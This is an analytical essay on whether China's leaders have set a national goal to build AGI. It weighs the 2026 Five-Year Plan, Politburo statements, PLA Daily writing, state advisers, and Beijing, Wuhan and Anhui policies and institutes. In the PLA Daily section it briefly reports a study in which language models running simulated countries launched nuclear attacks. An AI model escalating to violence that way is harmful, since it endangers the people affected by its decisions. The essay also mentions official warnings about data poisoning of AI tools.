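"Explore" is a less feeble verb in science, where researchers explore what they do not yet know how to do. Elsewhere in the plan, the drafters promised to support "free exploration" (自由探索) in basic research. Experts disagree about how to build AGI and whether anyone soon can, so an order to finish it by 2030 would have been odd. The choice of "explore" therefore does not prove that the leaders are lukewarm. But the drafters did use stronger wording for other subjects. They wrote "accelerate the exploration" (加快探索) of AI-driven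 methods of doing science, but only "explore" for AGI (*tongyong rengong zhineng*).

Trivium reads the wording as hedging. It suggests that Beijing may not be convinced that scaling (making models more capable mainly by giving them more data and computing power) is the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. The word "paths" supports the first explanation, as does an instruction elsewhere in the plan to speed up work on new basic model architectures. Both explanations could be true.

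Costigan, writing this time in DigiChina's forum on the plan, took "pathways" as a sign of a longer-term goal. She compared the plan with the government work report, which sets out priorities for the year. The 2026 report covers AI Plus and open-source models but not AGI. She concluded that AGI belongs in a five-year plan "but isn't pressing enough to be included in the one-year plan". This is good evidence about urgency, because the same government presented both documents in the same month. AI in general was plainly urgent. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of it in the new five-year plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

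The plan's box on frontier research contains a stronger phrase, which neither Trivium nor Costigan discusses. The item on brain science ends with an instruction to "build brain-inspired general intelligence systems" (构建类脑通用智能系统). "Build" is a firmer verb than "explore". The word for "artificial" is also missing, so *tongyong* describes "intelligence" directly, as "general" does in English. This phrase arguably comes closer to mentioning AGI than the clause about exploring paths, which Costigan wrote was as close as the plan came.

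The instruction is still weak evidence of a national goal. It follows a list of work on understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and it sets no level of ability. A laboratory could probably satisfy it with a computer that imitates neurons and handles several kinds of task. The same box has a separate item for AI, which covers chips, software, model architectures, algorithms and safety but does not include general intelligence. AGI would naturally appear there if it were the main purpose of national AI research. The brain-science item is worth watching because it belongs to the part of the plan about national research projects. A budget and a lead institution for it would come closer to the third step than anything the central leadership has published so far.

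Trivium is wrong that the 2026 plan contains the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, because the same six characters appear in the State Council's 2017 plan. They may have meant something else in 2017, but Trivium counts them as AGI in 2026 without any fuller definition, so the earlier use should count too. The 2017 plan used the phrase to describe a kind of mathematical theory that scientists might study, whereas the 2026 plan calls for them to find a way to develop AGI itself. That change is just enough to justify the word "endorsed".

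### The candidate dates compared

| Date | Text or action | What it contains on *tongyong rengong zhineng* | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | One research topic in a box; absent from the dated goals | Named |
| October 2018 | Politburo study session | Nothing | None |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting on the economy | "Attach importance" to its development | Endorsed |
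| After April 2023 | Industry ministry's funding round | A funding focus, with clusters of 1,024 processors | Tasked, but only by a ministry and probably for large models |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Nothing | None |
| August 2025 | AI Plus | Nothing, according to Gong Ke; its targets are for adoption | None |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "Explore development paths" | Endorsed, weakly |

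The table shows no steady rise in the Chinese leadership's commitment to AGI. The term appears intermittently, and the commitment in 2026 is about the same as it was in April 2023. The Jamestown Foundation's article describes an AGI goal that "steadily moved from implicit objective to explicit policy goal" between 2017 and 2025, but it counts frontier research, large models and AI agents as forms of AGI policy. By that broader measure there is a rise, because Chinese leaders have plainly put more effort into AI of nearly every kind.

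The five-year plan of March 2026 was a fair test of the Jamestown article from October 2025, which forecast more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. The forecast about agents has held up well, since the AI Plus programme already had percentage targets and the new plan makes that programme central. The forecast about capability has not held up, because the plan's chapters on AI don't set a level that models should reach, as an AGI goal of the kind Jamestown describes would require. They call only for a system to evaluate what models can do.

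The evidence still supports the paper's broader claim that Beijing wants both frontier research and diffusion. Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic theory in 2018 and again in 2025, and the 2026 plan has long passages on both research and adoption. The passages on research are evidence against the view that Chinese policy is interested only in applications. The further claim, that the leaders have AGI in mind as the frontier, is weaker. They could want the best models in the world for prestige, security and growth without having decided what those models should lead to.

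The best single date is probably 28 April 2023, when the Party's top leaders first publicly said that developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* mattered. March 2026 is better for readers who give more weight to formal plans than to meeting readouts. Neither date marks the start of a national AGI goal in the sense used here, because the leaders didn't assign anyone to build it.

Local officials' later plans show which parts of central policy they are acting on. In July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal Government published its AI plan for the five-year period, *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). Its main goals for 2030 include a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan and an adoption rate above 90 percent for new AI devices and agents. The adoption target matches the one in AI Plus. Officials in Chongqing can copy an adoption rate into a plan and report on it every year, but they have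 no clear way to measure progress on an instruction to "explore development paths."

### Leaders on competition

Chinese leaders clearly intend to compete in AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to win superiority in the field, and Chorzempa noted that the 2026 plan refers to winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise to avoid "unrestrained" competition in AI is poor evidence against a race, because it concerns how China competes and a country can race with restraint. The promise also doesn't show whether China is competing for AGI or for something else, such as factory robots.

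At his first formal meeting with ministers in January 2026, Xi Jinping put AI in the same class as quantum computing and biotechnology and likened it to the industrial revolution and the early internet, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI can change the human* (2026). He also urged a whole-nation effort to remove technical bottlenecks, but warned provinces against reckless spending and against imposing AI tools everywhere in the same way.

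The industrial revolution and the internet changed the world over decades, and countries could grow rich by adopting technology they had not invented. A leader who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a permanent lead would be more likely to compare it to the atomic bomb, and less worried about provinces spending too much. TechRadar based its story on another outlet's report, so the exact wording should not carry much weight. But its substance agrees with the readout of 2025 and with the five-year plan that followed two months later.

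In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI but again used different terms, with Washington describing the subject as "super intelligence" and Beijing describing it as AI. China's leadership has never publicly made superintelligence its aim, and its choice of term is consistent with that. The term would also suit a leadership that had this aim but preferred not to advertise it, so it doesn't show whether China is pursuing superintelligence.

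## Party newspapers, military writings and state advisers

The 2026 five-year plan mentions *tongyong rengong zhineng* in one twelve-character clause, without explanation. Scientists who advise the state, professors at a military university and a security minister have written about AI at much greater length, usually in publications the Party controls. Their editors check articles against official positions, so an article shows what the Party would let its author say, but not that the leaders agree.

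A lecture to officials shows what they were told, but not what they decided. CSIS, an American think tank that translates Chinese policy texts, notes that the topics of Politburo study sessions can signal which issues the leaders consider important.

The author's post also matters. A minister has the staff and money to act on his own argument. The director of a state laboratory probably understands the technology better, but has an interest in telling the government that more research is needed. A professor at a military university influences what officers learn, but has much less say in what the army buys.

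Some authors hold more than one role. Song-Chun Zhu, for example, sits on the national committee of the state's main political advisory body and founded a Beijing institute devoted to AGI. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that he told a forum at Peking University in January 2025 that the race to general AI was a struggle over the narrative even more than a technological competition. His speech shows that a state adviser can talk openly of such a race. He would also benefit if the government believed in the race.

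### What two senior scientists told the state

In autumn 2018, around the time Gao Wen briefed the Politburo, the Standing Committee of China's national legislature heard a lecture on AI from Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) described general intelligence as the human brain's all-round ability to see, hear, judge, reason, learn and plan. He gave "strong AI" as another name for general AI. He was describing AGI in the usual sense, since his standard was the whole range of human ability.

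He also said that the brain can "draw inferences about other cases from one case", nearly the same praise that the People's Daily gave general AI in 2023. A state adviser was using this vocabulary four years before ChatGPT existed, which is slight evidence that the 2023 author was not thinking only of chatbots.

Tan called human-level machine intelligence the "grand ultimate goal" of AI and the move from specialised to general AI an "inevitable trend". He mentioned work already under way abroad, including that of Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and a Microsoft laboratory with more than 100 scientists. But he told the legislators that general AI was "still in its starting phase" and that one of the public's mistakes was to believe it would arrive quickly. He said unrealistic goals had caused several of the field's past slumps, and that local governments and investors were already swarming into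 AI "like bees". He wanted staged goals and stronger basic research, since China ranked first for the number of AI papers but 34th for how often other researchers cited them, adjusted for field.

A legislator could have left this lecture believing both that AGI was worth wanting and that it was a long way off. Analysts of Chinese policy often treat doubt about timing as lack of interest, and Tan's lecture shows why that is a mistake. It is poor evidence of what advisers expect now, though. The legislature heard another lecture on AI in 2024, which appears in a list of translations by Cowhig (2026), in *Preventing AI Doomsday?*

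*Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, Gao's People's Daily essay of 24 February 2025, is more recent and appeared in a more political setting. It ran on page 9, in a column for studying Xi Jinping Thought. Writers in such a column are supposed to explain what Xi has said, and Gao quotes him repeatedly. Gao's laboratory is a partner of Huawei and is under American trade restrictions.

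Gao discusses strong AI about halfway through the Chinese text, which the technology site Laoyaoba reprinted. After describing the transition from weak AI, he looks "further into the future" (着眼更长远的未来) and expects strong AI to have disruptive effects in every area. He adds that whoever breaks through first will dominate future development (谁率先实现突破，谁就掌握未来发展的主导权). He says that large models mark the start of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and will remain the main direction of its development for the foreseeable future.

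Chan has argued that Chinese discussions of AGI lack the winner-take-all framing common in the United States. Gao's sentence about the first to break through is a clear exception. But "whoever does this will have that" is a stock pattern in Chinese official prose. Earlier in the essay, Gao applies it to AI in general, and he quotes Xi applying it to big data and AI. Many readers would have taken his sentence about AGI as ordinary encouragement.

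Gao's recommendations are better evidence of what he wanted the state to do. He invokes the whole-nation system for large models, computer vision, human-machine collaboration and autonomous unmanned systems. He also asks for Chinese-made chips, a national computing network, support for open-source models, wider use of AI in industry, international exchange and rules on ethics. He mentions neither strong AI nor *tongyong rengong zhineng* in this part of the essay. Even if Gao believed that the first country to reach strong AI would dominate, he did not ask for a programme to build it.

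The People's Daily also prints different accounts of AI. In August 2025, when AI Plus was launched, an article in the newspaper (People's Daily, 2025) described both AI and the internet as general-purpose technologies, and AI Plus as a continuation of the 2015 "Internet Plus" programme. An analyst who relied on only one of these two articles could cite the newspaper in support of either side of the debate.

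### The PLA Daily on AGI and war

On 21 January 2025 the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published a full page on AGI. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025) consider whether AGI would end war, become the ultimate deterrent, change the nature of war or overturn military theory. The article appeared two months after the USCC called for an American AGI programme, but they don't mention it.

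The newspaper's editor introduces AGI as intelligence considered "on par with that of humans". After the full Chinese term appears once, Rong and Hu use the English letters. Their translator, who posted an English version on the forum LessWrong in 2026, takes this as a sign that they mean AGI in the transformative sense. That reading fits most of the article, which is the Chinese military text closest to the American debate. But Rong and Hu do not fully separate AGI from today's chatbots. They call large language models a "representative form of AGI" and describe AGI's short development cycles as if it already existed, while elsewhere they treat it as a future technology that may one day surpass people.

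Rong and Hu argue that AGI would react faster and know more than any person and, "more importantly", would speed up science and technology. They reject the view that large models can only improve existing weapons and make staff work more efficient. People who hold that view compare AI with cyberwarfare, for which many countries once had high hopes and which, Rong and Hu concede, now looks somewhat overrated. Their argument is close to one premise of the dominance doctrine, but they do not claim that a small lead would grow until nobody could catch up.

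But they also expect AGI to spread, because it would be easier to use than nuclear, biological or chemical technology. Countries that had fallen behind would probably send immature AGI weapons into battle, and cheap equipment could set off a new arms race, as drones have begun to do among small and medium-sized states. If AGI spreads this easily, the first country to build it may not keep its advantage for long.

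Rong and Hu doubt that AGI would bring peace. According to one theory, wars begin because governments misjudge each other's strength or will, so better intelligence should prevent some of them. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would reduce such errors but think it could also make commanders overconfident. Swarms of fast autonomous weapons would be good at attacking and hard to defend against, which would make striking first the best defence.

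They see a dilemma in deterrence. AGI loses much of its power to deter if people keep the authority to fire, but handing over that authority leaves life-and-death decisions to machines. The authors cite a study in which language models running simulated countries launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral starting position. They credit the study to Cornell University, but the translator traced it to researchers at Stanford and several other American institutions. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one.

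AGI might also change how armies win. It could use fluent language and faked images to mislead commanders, shape public opinion before a conflict and weaken an enemy's will to fight, perhaps without bloodshed. Rong and Hu still think war would remain a way to force an enemy to submit, and that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values. They expect AGI to help scholars reinterpret the classics of military theory but not to grasp the practical side of war.

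The article says that the military must treat AGI as a priority in future operations and "boldly embrace" its arrival while remaining cautious. It calls on the military to understand the concept, study it and strengthen oversight. The most urgent tasks it names are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with it. It doesn't propose building AGI, and it proposes no institution, budget or date, so it reaches "endorsed" at most on the four-step scale, and that rating applies only to its authors. A secret weapons programme is unlikely to be proposed in a newspaper column, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the PLA has one.

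Both authors work at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. It reports directly to the Central Military Commission, through which Xi controls the armed forces. Hu Xiaofeng was a major general and the chief designer of the army's first large computer wargaming system. Xi signed the order for one of Hu's commendations. By 2020, Hu's recorded lectures on the science of war had been played more than 33 million times on a PLA education platform. Many officers probably pay attention to what he writes about AGI.

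The newspaper nevertheless ran the article in its "Military Forum" section, in a long series on how AI will change war. Articles in such a series present ideas for officers to discuss and do not set doctrine. Rong and Hu phrase many of their main points as questions. In an afterword, the editor, Ye Chaoyang, recommends patience, observing that whenever people think AI has come 90 percent of the way to general AI, they look back and find that it has barely passed 10 percent.

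### Other military and security writing

According to the translator of Rong and Hu, no other military writers visibly took up the article's argument, which makes it weaker evidence of PLA thinking. PLA writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models, buying equipment and connecting AI to command and surveillance systems. The translator still thinks it wrong to assume that nobody near the top of the Chinese system is thinking strategically about AGI. Hu's position makes that view reasonable, but some senior officers could have thought about AGI without the PLA wanting to build it.

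Later writing on national security also uses the framework of "empowerment," although Rong and Hu had argued that AGI would do much more than that. Zhu's October 2025 article *AI Empowerment of National Security* starts from the Party's instruction to promote "technological empowerment" in this field. "Empowerment" and "enabling" both translate *funeng* (赋能), the usual official word for what AI does to existing industries.

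Open publications show what military authors are teaching and debating, but they can't reveal secret plans. In these publications, at least one prominent PLA professor takes AGI seriously, while most of the discussion concerns systems the army can use now.

Civilian security officials have more power than these professors. In April 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in *Qiushi*. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists the six kinds of threat he identified, which range from foreign-backed subversion, separatism and espionage to the "great power technology contest". Chen leads an agency that can act on these threats, so his list is good evidence that the state treats technological rivalry as a security matter, although AGI is not one of the six categories.

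His ministry's public warnings concern much more ordinary uses of AI. In July 2025 it cautioned that malicious actors could use AI to spread disinformation and steal data, according to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025). In April 2026, according to Trivium China, it warned about "data poisoning", the corruption of information that AI tools rely on. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) describes a warning two months later about "relay stations", which give users access to several language models through one service. Because the ministry writes these notices to change how people use AI today, they would probably look much the same if it were also worried about AGI.

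Party and state media do discuss AI far beyond human ability. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts from a People's Daily commentator's interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about superintelligence. Zeng argued that safety should come first, and the headline included the phrase "better slow than sorry", though the editors added that the views were not necessarily theirs. *Qiushi* has also printed a warning about an "intelligence explosion". Both pieces are evidence that Chinese editors will allow discussion of such AI, at least as a danger, but neither urges China to build it.

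Searching Party writing for "general intelligence" can turn up texts about something other than AGI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence*, a theoretical article by Chen from March 2026, appears to take the phrase in its title from Marx, whose "general intellect" is the knowledge that a whole society builds up and uses in its machines.

### The state think tank's report

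The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry, and its staff work closer to ordinary policymaking than most of these authors. Chan notes that its January 2026 report on the AI industry explicitly discusses AGI. He argues that this counts against a secret programme, because a government that wanted to hide its interest in AGI would be unlikely to let its own think tank publish on the subject. The report is evidence that the term is not banned, but a government could allow general discussion of AGI and still keep a particular project secret.

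The preface to CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026) is mainly about the use of AI. It describes 2025 as a year in which AI moved from "having ability" (有能力) to "having uses" (有用处), and discusses agents, robots, farming, manufacturing and services. It also covers the frontier, reporting that competition over computing infrastructure has reached gigawatt scale and that models now improve by interacting with the real world. The ministry could use this to plan for wider adoption or for more capable models, but the preface does not commit it to either.

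### Do influential advisers doubt that AGI is near?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China is not racing to AGI. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent, and see today's methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough to reach it. The top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and it is unclear whether they want it at all.

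On their account, China's leaders want AI to help the country move away from growth based on cheap exports. They point to policies that support AI adoption and private business, and find no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. They conclude that the real race is among American companies, which use the idea of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since co-written a paper on how those companies promoted the race story, and much of Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is based on it. American companies may well have exaggerated China's ambitions for their own benefit, but this would not show what those ambitions are.

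The claim that advisers do not expect AGI soon is hard to check because the article doesn't name any of them. Looking at scientists whom state bodies chose as lecturers is one way to avoid picking names to suit a conclusion. Tan told the legislature in 2018 that general AI would take a long time. In 2025 Gao, who had lectured to the Politburo, still placed the effects of strong AI in the more distant future. Both men's views fit the claim, but two people are a small sample.

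Gao's views fit the rest of the argument less well. He expected large models to remain the main route to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, showing more confidence in current methods than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke attribute to most advisers. He also thought that whoever reached strong AI first would dominate. Advisers can consider AGI distant and still want China to reach it first, so doubts about timing do not show that they are uninterested in a race.

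The claim that leaders have not made AGI a priority is better supported. Gao was explaining Xi's views on AI in a column created for that purpose, where a national AGI goal would have been an obvious thing to mention, but he listed many other priorities instead. The later texts don't change this. Chen wrote about technological rivalry in general, CAICT concentrated on uses, and Zeng wanted superintelligence to come slowly if at all. The five-year plan's instruction to "explore" paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng* is the main official development since September 2025 that counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, but it is weak evidence.

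Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument is weakest on the military. According to the translator of Rong and Hu, Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged in a June 2025 paper that he had no insight into China's defence sector. The PLA Daily article fills a little of that gap by showing that military thinkers had considered AGI as a strategic threat eight months before he and Loke wrote, but it does not indicate that anyone had been ordered to build AGI.

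A more recent article in The Wire China disputes the whole approach. It starts with the release of two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which surprised people who thought Chinese laboratories were not focused on the frontier. The article blames this "misconception" on analysts who infer from Beijing's emphasis on deployment that China is "not AGI-pilled". That is a fair criticism of anyone who judges companies by government documents, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were writing about leaders and their advisers.

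## Local governments and state-funded institutes

In 2020, Beijing's city government was backing an institute named after *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence), more than two years before the Politburo first used the phrase. In May 2021, a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for general artificial intelligence with Huawei and a state research institute. Local officials in China often act before the central government does, and this does not always mean that they know its plans.

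### Why local governments use new terms early

CSET notes that national technology programmes usually begin as local "demonstrations" (示范). Officials who start early can hope that the central government will choose their project as the national model, but they may also just be helping local companies. In February 2023 Beijing's municipal economy and information technology bureau promised to support leading firms in matching ChatGPT, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Government Pledges Support for Homegrown Answer to ChatGPT* (2023). The Politburo endorsed *tongyong rengong zhineng* two months later, but the bureau had a good reason to act anyway, since Baidu and many other AI companies are based in the city.

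Once the leadership has used a term, local governments have a reason to apply it to work they already do. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia known in the industry mainly for its data centres, held a contest for applications of *tongyong rengong zhineng* in December 2023. The Jamestown Foundation reports that more than 120 companies took part. Cities also compete for each other's companies. Chengdu would pay venture capital firms up to 10 million yuan for bringing in AI companies they had backed elsewhere, according to a 2023 draft policy carried by 上海证券报 (the Shanghai Securities News). Chengdu called this simply AI policy, while Anhui recruits companies in much the same way under the heading of *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

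Local governments generally change the titles of their AI policies and project calls to match the central government's wording. In April 2025 Shanghai's economy and informatization commission invited bids for *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence) projects. After the State Council issued AI Plus in August, the commission invited applications for "AI Plus" projects, aiming for at least 100 technical breakthroughs and 200 demonstration applications by the end of 2027. Beijing used *tongyong rengong zhineng* in the title of its 2023 measures, then published a plan that CSET translated as *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024). Its January 2026 plan, described by Wang Nan (2026) in China City News, has only "AI" in the title and sets a target of a trillion-yuan core industry within two years. Anhui, however, kept *tongyong rengong zhineng* in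 the title of its August 2025 policies.

### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the earliest clear case of a state-funded institute named after artificial general intelligence. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China in September 2020 to set it up. According to the Jamestown Foundation, its backers were Beijing's municipal Party committee and government, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Education, with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners.

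The World Robot Conference's exhibitor profile, *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, gives BIGAI's mission as finding a unified theory, building "general intelligent agents" and making life better for everyone. The agents are supposed to have the core cognitive abilities of a human being. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as software that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability on most tasks, and calls BIGAI the only Chinese laboratory that openly has AGI as its sole mission. Since the standard is human ability, "AGI" is the right translation here.

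Zhu does not think large language models will lead to AGI. He once worked on data-driven AI, and in 2005 he created what a March 2025 feature in *Science* called the first large annotated image dataset. In that feature, which BIGAI reprinted in *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, he compared popular AI models to smartphones, which people call smart because they have many functions. In his view, the models are no more truly intelligent than the phones.

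Zhu's alternative is "small data, big tasks". Whereas a language model is trained on enormous amounts of text to continue it, he wants a system that learns from few examples, as a child does, and can then handle many kinds of task. BIGAI's *A Dedicated Team in Pursuit of Artificial General Intelligence* attributes the approach to findings from cognitive science and developmental psychology. The approach requires a top-down framework, in which the system's existing beliefs and desires affect what it perceives. Researchers give an agent values that motivate it to explore, then place it in a real or simulated environment where it can learn from the results. Zhu calls placing AI in such an environment "embodiment".

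BIGAI's best-known creation is Tong Tong (通通), a simulated little girl whom the institute presented in 2024 as the world's first "general intelligent agent". According to the institute's 2026 brochure, Beijing's city government mentioned her in its work report that year. Zhu started special classes in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021. In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University set up a national key laboratory of general AI, with Zhu as director. The university says the laboratory's tasks include developing unified theories, cognitive architectures, and an operating system and programming languages for AGI.

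The national key laboratory is some of the best evidence that central officials, and not only the city, have paid for work on AGI. On the four-step scale, the city of Beijing has reached "tasked", and the two ministries behind BIGAI arguably have too. China as a whole has not, because ministries fund many lines of research that the leaders never mention, and neither the Party leadership nor the State Council has publicly given BIGAI or anyone else the job of developing AGI.

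CSET reports that Zhu told high-level state bodies that his AGI project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes that had given China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite by 1970. He was probably appealing for support on that scale, which would mean that he did not think AGI had it yet. When CSET published this in May 2023, BIGAI had recruited about 30 leading scientists trained in the United States and Britain, a strong group for a new institute but vastly smaller than the bomb programmes. The five-year plan of 2026 has only a single clause about "exploring" paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which suggests that the leadership had not accepted Zhu's comparison.

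The city also supports the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which is about two years older and has spent much of its effort on the large models that Zhu distrusts. Its WuDao 2.0, from 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, and an early 2023 article on the Global Times website called it the largest model in the world. The Wire China notes that American officials have since put BAAI on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it.

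In June 2026 BAAI released four AI agents, which Zheng Cuiying described in the China Securities Journal. One reads heart scans, and BAAI's president says it is as accurate as the best specialists at the Beijing hospital that helped develop it. Another is meant to take a research project from the literature search to the finished paper. BAAI presented all four as useful products, though researchers might see a system like the research agent as a step towards AGI.

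The city is therefore funding two institutes that disagree about how to make AI more general, which looks more like hedging than a commitment to Zhu's theory. Despite its name, BIGAI also develops specialised AI. In January 2026, China Daily (2026) reported that BIGAI and its partners had developed a "general artificial intelligence (AGI) system" called TongGeometry, but the system only sets and solves geometry problems.

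### The Wuhan experiment

Zhu's ideas are also central to CSET's study of Wuhan, which Hannas, Chang and Daniel Chou published in May 2025. They argue that the city is a test bed for an alternative route to AGI, and that American observers have missed it because they were focused on large models.

Two groups of researchers from Beijing work there, both in the East Lake high-tech zone. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation partnered with Huawei and the zone on the 2021 platform, which was supposed to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. The institute also leads Wuhan AI Research, which opened that December with plans for 200 researchers. It helped develop Zidong Taichu, a large multimodal model with a claimed 100 billion parameters. Peking University opened another institute in the zone in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist.

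The Peking University institute's main project is a "large-scale social simulator" (大型社会模拟器). Chen Shuo, who heads a laboratory at BIGAI, says that it builds a virtual society of millions of people in a realistic 3D environment. Each simulated person is an agent with its own modelled values. The agents interact, and officials can watch the possible long-term effects of a decision before making it. Zhu introduced version 1.0 in October 2024 and said that cities could use it for early warning and for monitoring the movement of people.

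CSET's argument that this is a route to AGI depends on a feedback loop. AI working in a city's factories, services and offices would learn from real life rather than a fixed collection of text. As it became more intelligent, it would do its work better and so gain more experience to learn from. Values chosen to suit the Party would guide what it explores and keep its output acceptable. If this worked, spreading AI through the economy would itself be a way to build AGI, and much of the debate about whether Beijing prefers adoption or AGI would no longer matter.

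However, there is little evidence so far that it works. The paper relies heavily on the institutes' own websites, local newspapers, and notices from the city and the development zone. These sources can establish who opened what and when, but they are much less reliable on what the technology can do, because institutes and local governments want to attract money and attention. The description of the simulator as a new form of AGI comes from a news release in which Wu Zhiqiang, who runs the Peking University institute in Wuhan with Zhu, described his own project. He and Zhu mention uses in city management. A program could simulate crowds very well without becoming any better at law or physics. The paper presents the feedback loop as the developers' vision rather than as a measured result.

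Some of CSET's inferences about the state are also too strong. CSET says that a January 2025 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main agency for research grants, "confirmed" state backing for the simulator. The passage CSET quotes is about realistic simulation of physical environments and mentions neither Wuhan nor society. The guide does cover AGI research and has a section on "humanlike" learning, so central grant money was evidently available for such work.

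The study similarly treats a slogan on Wuhan AI Research's website, "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country", as a sign that China intends to roll out AGI from the city, but Chinese institutions routinely use such slogans. The study also isn't independent evidence of a national AGI goal, because it assumes one from the start, based mainly on the same team's earlier reading of the single phrase in the 2017 plan.

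The simulator may well matter, though perhaps more for surveillance than for AGI. In February 2025, 16 researchers at Tsinghua published a paper on a similar "testbed for computational social experiments". They studied, among other subjects, how inflammatory messages spread.

### Beijing's 21 measures

Beijing's city government issued its measures on *tongyong rengong zhineng* on 23 May 2023, less than a month after the Politburo meeting. The city's abridged English version translates the term as "AGI" throughout (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023). The measures carry out a broader plan for 2023 to 2025 whose title includes "artificial intelligence" but not "general".

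In clauses 1 to 3, on computing power, the city promises partnerships with cloud companies, new public computing centres and a single platform for managing capacity across several clouds. Heide adds that the city wanted Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre to pool and subsidise capacity for teams training large models, and also planned to draw on neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Clauses 4 to 6 deal with data, including Chinese text for training and a platform where specialists can label it.

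Clauses 7 to 10 concern the models themselves. The city wants better algorithms, tools for cleaning data, public tests of large models, and software that works with AI chips. Heide also found an interest in "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), which means getting a model to do what people intend. Researchers who worry about AGI often use this term, but any company with a chatbot faces the same problem.

Clause 11 is about new paths. It covers basic theory for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, together with general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence.

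Clauses 12 to 17 promote uses in government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, driverless cars and city management. In the English version, the city supports the "practical application of AGI technologies" in finance, with customer support as one of the priorities, so "AGI technologies" here can only mean large models or something similar.

Clauses 18 to 21, on oversight, provide for trials of flexible regulation, help for companies with security assessments, protection of personal data and training in research ethics. According to Heide, models that can influence public opinion on a large scale need a security assessment. Concern about chatbots, rather than human-level AI, could explain all four clauses.

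Twenty of the 21 clauses would therefore suit any 2023 AI policy that treated large models as important. Only clause 11 is clearly about something further off, and even it does not mention human ability, so strictly speaking, none of the clauses applies only to human-level AI. The numerical targets in the city's policies that month do not require human-level AI either. Jin (2023), in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*, reports that Beijing wanted its core AI industry to grow by 10 percent a year and reach 300 billion yuan by 2025, a goal it could meet by selling cameras and chatbots.

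Clause 11 does have substance, though. Its combination of basic theory, general agents and embodiment closely resembles BIGAI's programme. City officials may well have written it with the institute in mind, in which case BIGAI already had the task and the means to carry it out.

### Anhui and Shanghai

Anhui, an inland province west of Shanghai, released its three-year plan for *tongyong rengong zhineng* in October 2023. Xuancheng's science and technology bureau (宣城市科学技术局) posted the full text, *安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）* (2023). Anhui promises in the plan to be among the first to enter the "general AI era" by 2025 (率先进入通用人工智能时代). If the phrase meant AGI, Anhui would have promised human-level AI within about two years, a firmer commitment than any the central government has made.

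The rest of the sentence describes a much more modest goal, a province with plenty of computing power, open data, leading large models, widespread applications and many companies. Xinhua's *East China's Anhui to boost artificial intelligence innovations* (2023) gives the computing target as 14,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Anhui's models were to lead the country in language, programming and reasoning across all academic subjects, an ambitious target that officials set by comparison with other Chinese models rather than with people.

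One of the plan's 19 tasks is to explore "other paths" (其他路径) to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, through brain-inspired and embodied systems and a combination of neural networks with symbolic logic. Anhui hoped to lead international research by doing this. Another task, on security, includes a sentence about studying the risks of such new technologies in advance. The remaining tasks are ordinary industrial policy. Officials would subsidise computing, reserve 10 percent of planned capacity to attract makers of Chinese chips, develop models for electric cars, marketing and the courts, and set up an AI fund of at least 20 billion yuan.

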